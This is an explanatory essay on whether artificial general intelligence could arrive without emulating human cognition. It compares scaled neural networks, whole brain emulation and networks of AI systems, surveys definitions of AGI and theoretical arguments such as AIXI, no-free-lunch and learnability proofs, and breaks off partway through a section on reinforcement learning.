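# Could artificial general intelligence arrive without emulating human cognition? Scaled neural networks, whole brain emulation and networks of machines

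## What are the three routes, and what does it mean to emulate human cognition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The largest AI companies hope to reach it mainly by scaling, which means training artificial neural networks with more computation, more data and more adjustable connections. A far smaller field works towards whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular brain. Some researchers also think general ability could appear in a network of many AI systems, even if no single system has it.

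Only whole brain emulation aims to reproduce the mechanisms behind human thought. Whether AGI could arrive without them is partly a question for experiment, but it also depends on what people mean by "general intelligence" and "emulate", which writers on the subject use loosely.

### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) and add that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

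Some definitions of AGI are based on tasks. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition and rejects it because it leaves out physical tasks such as walking and because, in the paper's view, human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues use a lower bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that meets it to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are far better than people at some tasks but still not general enough.

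Burnell and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, instead list ten human mental faculties that an AGI should match. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then plot where the system falls in the human range.

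Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also define AGI by its faculties, but they set a pass mark. An AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they score it on ten abilities taken from the tests psychologists use on people, each worth ten points. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Later models have scored higher overall, but GPT-5's uneven profile shows how a system can excel at some abilities while lacking others.

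AGI can also be defined in economic terms. The Charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the vaguer phrase "generally smarter than humans", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described new company principles that put less weight on AGI than the 2018 Charter did.

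A system can meet one of these thresholds and fail another. A perfect software copy of an ordinary, well-educated adult, running at normal speed, would pass the test of Hendrycks and colleagues almost by definition, but it would fail the Charter's, which requires a system to outperform people. A model with no lasting memory might fail the first test but meet the Charter's by taking over a great deal of paid work, with ordinary databases serving as its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this difference, saying that their definition concerns human-level AI and leaving economic measures to others. DeepMind's earlier *Levels of AGI* avoids a single threshold. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it grades depth of performance separately from breadth and adds a scale for autonomy.

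All of these definitions are about performance, which is what matters for the question of emulation. Burnell and colleagues state that they measure what a system can accomplish and stay neutral on how. Hendrycks and colleagues lean a little the other way, preferring tests of separate human abilities over broad tasks that a machine might solve by some workaround. Even so, a machine with nothing like a brain inside could pass.

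### Neurons, networks and agents

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when enough of them arrive close together, fires a brief electrical pulse. The pulse reaches the next cell at a synapse, a junction where it usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with activity, and most neuroscientists think that much of learning and memory consists of such changes. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a fruit fly about 140,000, and a human roughly 86 billion.

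An artificial neural network borrows the outline of this and drops most of the rest. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset that the network also learns, and f might simply replace negative totals with zero. Engineers stack these units in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. One unit does very little, but a large network has billions of weights or more, and its abilities depend on their values.

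A training program sets those values automatically. It starts with random weights, runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how wrong the outputs are. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this with batch after batch of examples.

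For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that followed. If "Paris" got 10%, the error is about 2.3; if it got 90%, the error is about 0.1. This calculation does not include how a person came to write the sentence. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and the training program adjusts it towards those that scored well.

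An agent is a system, today usually a language model with tools and memory, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes (a web search, say, or a line of code), feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next action. Some agents can also call on other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues argue that testers should judge the whole system, because the bare model is often hard to separate out and isn't what people use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, since the same model counts as more intelligent when it has better software around it. This matters for the network route, where the general ability is supposed to belong to the whole system and not to any of its parts.

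### Copying the brain, copying the mind, matching the results

"Emulating human cognition" can mean copying the brain's physical workings, copying how the mind is organised, or only matching what people can do. Someone who says that AGI must emulate human thought might mean any of these, and they are very different requirements.

The strictest meaning of "emulate" comes from brain research. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original from the same starting conditions and inputs, but it may reach them by quite different inner steps. An emulation gives the same outputs because it runs the same inner causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Nobody yet knows which level is enough. A modeller can treat a neuron as a single point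 that sums its inputs and fires, divide it into compartments, or model its individual molecules.

Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum standard, under which a model counts as a brain emulation only if it covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes different types of cell and runs on the timescale at which neurons fire. A model can meet this minimum and still be a poor emulation, since how closely it matches the living brain is measured separately.

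Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the writer never recorded, it will most likely make up something plausible. A true emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain structure that stores it, or report that there was no such memory. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains, with different childhoods, could have produced the same pages.

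This seems right as an argument against recovering a person from their writings, but it doesn't carry over so easily to AGI. General intelligence needs abilities such as reasoning and learning, and a system can have those without having anyone's childhood. Zanichelli and colleagues also make the broader claim that the diary model would probably fail in unfamiliar situations because it never captured the causes behind the text. That is very plausible for one diary, but the example can't settle whether the same is true of a model trained on the writing of millions of people and then on tasks with checkable answers.

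Cognitive architectures are a looser kind of copying. They aim to reproduce the mind's functional organisation (which memory systems it has, what passes between them and in what order) without copying the brain's cells. Two of the best known are Soar and ACT-R, and *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the design they share. Perception delivers information to a working memory, which also holds the current goals. Declarative memory stores facts and experiences. Procedural memory stores skills, usually as rules with conditions and actions, and a motor module acts on the world.

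Suppose the task is to count from two to four. Working memory holds the goal and the current number, two. A rule whose conditions match this state fires and triggers a search of declarative memory, which returns the fact that three follows two. Another rule then changes the current number to three, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule fires at four. In models of human behaviour, choosing and applying one such action takes about 50 milliseconds. Planning and language use come from long sequences of these steps, not from modules of their own.

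ACT-R follows human cognition more closely than Soar does. Its main purpose is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build capable general agents. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, by Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, associates ACT-R's modules with distinct regions of the cortex. Even within this tradition, resembling people and being capable can conflict. ACT-R confines working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar lets it grow without limit. Laird judges that Soar's freedom makes complex agents easier to build, but also makes the program less likely to reproduce the limits of human short-term memory.

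The two programs also differ in how they organise a mind. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, built a counting model in each and used ChatGPT to translate between them, with experts correcting the drafts. Soar's nested states had to be flattened to fit ACT-R's buffers, and ACT-R's rules had no one-to-one counterpart in Soar. Both versions eventually counted correctly, so an observer can infer very little from correct counting about which organisation produced it, whether in a program or a person.

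The weakest sense of emulation requires a machine only to achieve the results of human cognition, by any internal process. The definitions of AGI need only this sense, and "emulation" is the wrong word for it. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms it is simulation at most, and even that may be too strong, since a machine can match people's abilities without producing the same outputs, including the same mistakes.

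### Where each route falls

Whole brain emulation would emulate human cognition in a strict sense. Researchers would record a living brain's activity, then slice and image the preserved tissue, and build a working model from the recordings and images. The result could still not be a copy of the person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions cruder outcomes, such as a humanlike mind that isn't any particular person, or one that can do some human tasks but is alien in other respects.

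Scaled networks belong at the loose end, because training pushes them towards the right outputs without specifying the inner steps. Despite the word "neural", typical artificial networks sit at the "pure simulation" extreme of the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use for brain models, at least for cell types and timing. Their units are all of one kind, and they have no real equivalent of the moment at which a neuron fires. But the text that language models learn to predict comes from human minds, and one way to predict a person's next sentence is to work through something like that person's reasoning. A simulation may therefore reproduce some of the original's inner steps, even though it doesn't have to, and we can find out whether this has happened only by examining the inside of the trained networks.

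A network of systems could be made up of language models, specialised programs or people. The hope is that, by dividing up work and exchanging results, they can do together what none of them could do alone. Such a network does not copy any individual mind, and if it resembles anything human, it resembles a company or a market.

Cognitive architectures have largely dropped out of the current list of routes, but their ideas persist. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) links Soar to agents built on language models. Such an agent can have the same kinds of memory as Soar, arranged around a neural network that nobody organised like a mind, so it is hard to say how closely the agent imitates human cognition.

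### Vinge, Bostrom and the list of routes

Lists of routes go back at least to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium cosponsored by NASA. It names four ways to reach superhuman intelligence, a higher bar than AGI. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. None of the four involves copying a brain into software. Vinge thought the methods that build on people could well be easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before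 2005 or after 2030.

The philosopher Bostrom (2009) arranges approaches to AI along a spectrum in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. The spectrum runs from "completely unnatural techniques" to whole brain emulation, which imitates biology most closely. He considers brain-inspired methods more certain to succeed eventually, because researchers can take apart, piece by piece, the one system already known to have general intelligence. But he adds that an unnatural or hybrid method might well arrive sooner.

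The 2014 book describes five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, the next set of notes from the same reading group, Bostrom treats the internet as a candidate for the last route and thinks it could improve through better communication, incentives and ways of pooling information. Like Vinge's version, this is mainly a network of people. The idea of a network made up mostly of AI agents became prominent later, after such agents had been developed.

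Scaled neural networks fit neither list neatly. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also from 2014, Bostrom separates AI that borrows principles from the brain, AI that programmers derive from mathematics, and AI that relies on brute computing force. Today's language models borrow some principles from the brain and rely heavily on computing force. Bostrom considered both approaches undesirable because they could succeed without their builders fully understanding what they had built.

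Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a more recent list, with four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: more scaling, new AI paradigms, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. They also leave out brain emulation, but they start from a world that already has AGI, where a copied brain would add less.

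## Is there a reason in principle why general intelligence must be human-like?

Definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do, so they allow for a machine that works nothing like a person. But such a machine may not be possible. To do everything people do, a system might need a mind organised like theirs, a body like theirs, or the same initial assumptions about the world. People were arguing about this before the term "artificial intelligence" existed.

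### Different machinery for the same job

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He recognized that a machine might fail the test while doing "something which ought to be described as thinking", just as a man would fail to pass for a machine because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. Turing considered this objection very strong, and answered only that the objection wouldn't matter if a machine did pass. Passing would therefore be good evidence of thought, but a machine that failed might still be thinking. Turing raised that possibility only as a question, and gave no reason to believe that anyone could build such a machine.

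The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more general reason in the 1960s. Some philosophers then held that a mental state such as pain was the same thing as a particular brain state. Putnam objected that an octopus can presumably feel pain too, although its nervous system is very unlike a mammal's. On this view, a state counts as pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads to. Quite different physical states could fill the same role, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability.

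*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with sorting. A program can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, or by inserting each item in turn into its place among those already sorted. A computer, a brain, a system of water pipes or a group of people could carry out either procedure. Whole brain emulation requires only that the brain's procedure can run on different hardware. An AGI that doesn't emulate human cognition also requires that a different procedure can do the same job.

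Different procedures can do the same job, but some are too slow to be useful. Sorting a million items by swapping neighbours can take about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. For a job much harder than sorting, it's conceivable that only one kind of procedure is fast enough, and that evolution found it. Multiple realisability can't rule this out. But anyone who believes it needs to support it with an argument about speed or memory, not just the fact that human minds are the only example so far.

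Many AI researchers prefer a comparison with flight. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) quotes a well-known version from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others "stopped imitating birds" and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. This simplifies the history a little, since Wilbur Wright watched how buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers built a similar mechanism into their aircraft.

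A bigger problem with the comparison is that nobody has a theory of intelligence as good as our theory of flight. Birds and aircraft both stay up by pushing air downwards with a wing, and aerodynamics explains why the wing is essential and the feathers aren't. Without an equally good theory of intelligence, nobody can say in advance which features of human thought are essential. Aircraft also do only part of what birds do. An airliner is useful even though it can't land on a branch, but an AGI with similar gaps would fail most of the definitions. Flight is a good reason to doubt that imitation is always the best engineering strategy, but a weak reason to expect that general intelligence can do without it.

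### A measure of intelligence that leaves humans out

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to supply something like the missing theory. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they make this exact with a simple model. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's score is

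Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could generate (chance included), provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.

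K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for guessing 10.

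The formula doesn't refer to people or to what goes on inside the agent. It ranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. This is because Deep Blue excels in only one complicated environment, while the simple program gains a little in almost all of them. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score very well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

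The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then considers all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Little in this design resembles human thought. AIXI is impossible to run, because finding the shortest program for something would require knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and give the right output. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will stop. Even if AIXI were given every value of K, calculating its expectations would be far too slow to be practical. AIXI therefore shows that non-human general intelligence is a coherent idea, but leaves open whether any machine of realistic size could have it.

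Another weakness of the measure is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language it is written in. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for many purposes. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed languages that make AIXI perform badly. In one, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An AIXI that starts with this language follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and so never learns that deviating was safe. A suitable choice of language can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude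 that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Someone therefore has to decide which environments matter, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues on more practical grounds that agents starting with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. This makes the case for human-likeness look stronger, because people start with a good deal of such knowledge.

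### The no-free-lunch theorem

The need for starting assumptions is a mathematical fact, as a small example shows. Three points in a row each have the value yes or no, so there are eight possible combinations. A learner sees the values at points 1 and 3 and has to guess the value at point 2. Suppose it always guesses the same value as at point 1.

| Point 1 | Point 3 | Guess for point 2 | Correct, over all eight functions | Correct, if the value changes at most once along the row |
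|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| no | yes | no | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| **Total** | | | **4 of 8** | **4 of 6** |

Whatever the learner sees, two functions fit it equally well, one with yes in the middle and one with no, so any guess is right for exactly one of them. No rule for guessing does better or worse than any other. Even a learner that always guessed the opposite of the answer at point 1 would be right for four of the eight functions.

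The mathematician David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Averaged over all possible yes/no problems, every learner is exactly 50% accurate on examples it hasn't seen (*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023).

The last column of the table shows how one rule can beat another. If the values change at most once along the row, two of the eight functions are ruled out, and copying point 1 is right for four of the remaining six. The opposite rule is now right for only two. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert expresses how performance depends on the likely functions as an inner product, a calculation that multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Roughly, for every possible function, one list holds the chance that it will turn up, and the other holds how well the learner's habits suit it. A learner does well when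 its habits suit the functions that are likely to turn up.

So any general learner, including a person, must have some built-in assumptions (researchers call them priors or inductive biases), and none can do well on every conceivable problem. But the theorem doesn't specify where those assumptions should come from. The assumption that values rarely change between neighbours isn't distinctively human, and neither is a preference for simple patterns, which according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* is enough for learning when the data really are simple.

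The theorem implies that general intelligence must be human-like only if no other assumptions fit the world as well as they need to, which seems doubtful. Evolution fitted human assumptions to finding food and mates and staying alive, problems that overlap only partly with those of, say, engineering. A system can also learn assumptions from one large body of data and apply them to the next task, without anyone building them in by hand.

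### What people know before they start

Lake and colleagues make the best-known case that machines lack something people have. Their main example is Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by hopping between moving ice floes. DeepMind had trained a network on it by reinforcement learning for the equivalent of 924 hours of play, but the network scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer with about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but one of these was barely better than random play after two hours of play. Two members of Lake's team watched two minutes of expert play online and matched or beat the gamer's average within about twenty minutes.

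People can also switch goals immediately. A person who understands Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, without hundreds more hours of practice. The network would have needed retraining to pursue a new goal.

Lake and colleagues attribute the gap to "start-up software", abilities that are present early in childhood. Infants expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. Children also build models of cause and effect, combine old concepts into new ones, and get better at learning itself. Someone new to Frostbite sees a character with a goal and objects that might help or hurt, and only has to learn the details.

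This is good evidence that fast learning needs rich prior knowledge. It isn't evidence that the knowledge must be human, and Lake and colleagues don't claim that it is. They describe AI that avoids human inspiration as "perfectly reasonable and useful". They also accept a reviewer's complaint that the contest was uneven because only the people began with prior knowledge. For their purposes, it doesn't matter whether the start-up software is innate or learned. A network trained first on thousands of other games, or on a library of text, would also start Frostbite with prior knowledge, though it would have acquired that knowledge in a way no child does.

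*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) builds human starting assumptions into the measurement of intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks that its developers didn't foresee, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that practice (their generalisation difficulty). Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because with unlimited practice data even a lookup table that finds the most similar past situation and copies the response could master any video game.

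Generalisation difficulty is the part of the definition that allows for novelty:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the real test, and T is the shortest one that does perfectly on the practice tasks. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when given T. The difficulty is zero if T passes the test, because practice covered everything, and approaches one if T is no help. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

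Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, generality only makes sense relative to some range of tasks. Human intelligence is general in the same way as a fit human body, which can climb mountains and play basketball but can't survive on Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a few dots on a page, but when psychologists ask for the longest route, people do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They can handle puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can't cope in four.

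Chollet argues that since people care about human tasks, a test should cover those tasks and assume only the knowledge that people are born with. His list of this knowledge comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, and covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The ARC puzzles, which became a prominent test of AI, grew out of this proposal.

Most of this concerns fair comparison. If two systems start with different knowledge, their learning speeds tell us little about their intelligence. But a test can use humans as its reference point without requiring the systems it measures to work like humans. Chollet accepts that very different intelligences could exist, and sees no reason why human efficiency should be an upper limit. He also argues that general AI systems should have Core Knowledge hard-coded. That is a claim about engineering, and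 the theorem supports only the weaker claim that these systems need some suitable assumptions, which could come from another source. Even Core Knowledge is only partly specific to humans, since Chollet notes that they share most of it with other primates.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought machines fell short of human intelligence because they lacked bodies. From the 1960s onwards, he argued that everyday skill doesn't consist of facts and rules. Any rule needs another rule about when to apply it, and so on without end, but people stop this regress by responding directly to the situation. They recognise a chair partly because they have bodies that bend and get tired. The regress argument was a powerful objection to the AI of the time, which consisted largely of hand-written rules. It has much less force against trained networks, which can respond to a situation without looking up an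 explicit rule.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recognised this in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) and made a different argument. Any set of examples allows many generalisations, as the three-point case shows. They argued that to pick the ones people find natural, a network would need to share human needs and emotions and have a human-like body. They may be right, although people have written a great deal about what having a body is like, and a network can learn from that. But a system without a body could generalise differently from people and still be right about a proof or a bridge. Their argument is stronger for work that depends on sharing people's reactions, such as comforting someone or judging whether a joke will offend.

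### The claim that learning human-like cognition is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that cognition is a kind of computation and that a machine could therefore have it in principle. But they say they have proved that nobody can create human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. If they were right, scaling would fail however much money companies spent on it.

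They imagine an engineer with perfect data, who can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour that people might show in it. The engineer may use any learning method, present or future, and has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, so |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink too fast as n, the length of the situations in bits, grows. If ten behaviours out of a thousand are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and chose such weak requirements to make its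 impossibility more striking.

The proof links it to a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that most experts believe have none.

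1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and give M the samples.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect predictor exists, M will almost certainly have found a program that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, M won't have found one either. The test score therefore reveals which case holds.
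5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is presumably no such solution, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They say that systems which seem human-like are decoys, and that rigorous testing will show how they differ from human minds.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2 above. M was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof allows its data to come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method could be excellent at learning how people behave even if it couldn't predict, say, the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure; records of human chess games, for instance,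 follow the rules of chess.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out things neural networks can already do. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks had learned to label ImageNet by 2012. The argument would even rule out learning whether a picture is darker than medium grey. The proof establishes only that some computable functions can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. As with no free lunch, a problem that is hard across all possible worlds may still be easy in this one if the learner's assumptions happen to fit.

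A defender could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and usually work through such algorithms on paper, and the written steps would make learning easier. Nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but an AGI doesn't need to.

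This reply seems to refute the proof as published, but as Guerzhoy acknowledges, it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Anyone repairing the proof would also have to explain why language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Their success makes it less plausible that human behaviour is among the hard cases, although no finite success can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows.

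Even a sound proof of this kind would show only that imitating human behaviour is intractable, because the engineer's program succeeds only when it does something that people might do in the same situation. A machine that answered every question correctly, but in ways that would never occur to a person, could fail that test and still meet most definitions of AGI. If imitating human behaviour turned out to be intractable, that would be a reason to aim for such a machine instead.

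## How does scaling a neural network produce general abilities, and how far has it got?

Developers first train a network to imitate people by continuing text they wrote, though van Rooij and colleagues think machine learning can't reproduce human behaviour in any realistic amount of time. They then train it on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding any method that works, and let the finished model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. They don't specify how a mind should work at any of these stages.

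### Learning by predicting text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that token, so the error shrinks as p rises. The easiest gains come from learning which tokens are common and which tend to follow one another. Learning grammar lowers the error further. Many of the remaining gains come from predicting tokens that depend on a fact or a calculation. The network needs a fact to continue "The chemical symbol for gold is", and it needs some way to multiply to continue "4,817 × 236 =", because there are about eight million pairs of a four-digit and a three-digit number, and hardly any of their products appear in print.

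In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the same process as compression. He thinks most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. The equivalence goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. A good code can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a token to which the model gave a probability of one half takes about one bit, and a token to which it gave one in a thousand takes about ten. Better prediction therefore means a smaller file. A table of eight million products takes far more room than the rule for multiplying, so a network with limited room predicts better if it learns the rule.

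Training doesn't guarantee that a network will develop a sound model of its subject. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes two experiments with different results. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, but its internal activity came to represent the board, and it used this representation to choose moves. Another team's networks learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but the map implicit in those networks was full of nonsensical routes. A network that makes few errors on ordinary examples may therefore have a sound model of its subject or a broken one that happens to work on familiar cases.

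### Scaling laws

Developers can predict quite well how far the error will fall. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or average error per token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

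DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a similar amount of computation the team could train a network a quarter of the size on more than four times as much data. They called this network Chinchilla.

| Model | N | D | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
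|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's N and D | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Gopher was limited more by its data than by its number of weights. Chinchilla's smaller network raises its loss by 0.031, but the extra data lowers it by 0.088, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. In the last row, ten times the weights and ten times the data take a hundred times the computation and lower the loss by only 0.12. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower it by about 0.06.

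In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues revised these constants after reconstructing the data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and finding that the published formula fitted them poorly. The paper's margins of error were also implausibly narrow, as they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With unrounded constants, it puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, which is 0.16 above its estimated floor, compared with 0.25 under the original formula. Other data and training methods would give different constants, but the general pattern of steady and shrinking gains has held up much better than the particular numbers.

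### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

A model that predicts text well will also predict mistakes, because people make them. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks pushes it towards continuations that succeed. The developer sets up a large collection of problems, such as programs to write or theorems to prove, along with software that checks the answers. In a typical version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program changes each weight w in proportion to

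Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∂ ln p(yᵢ)/∂w

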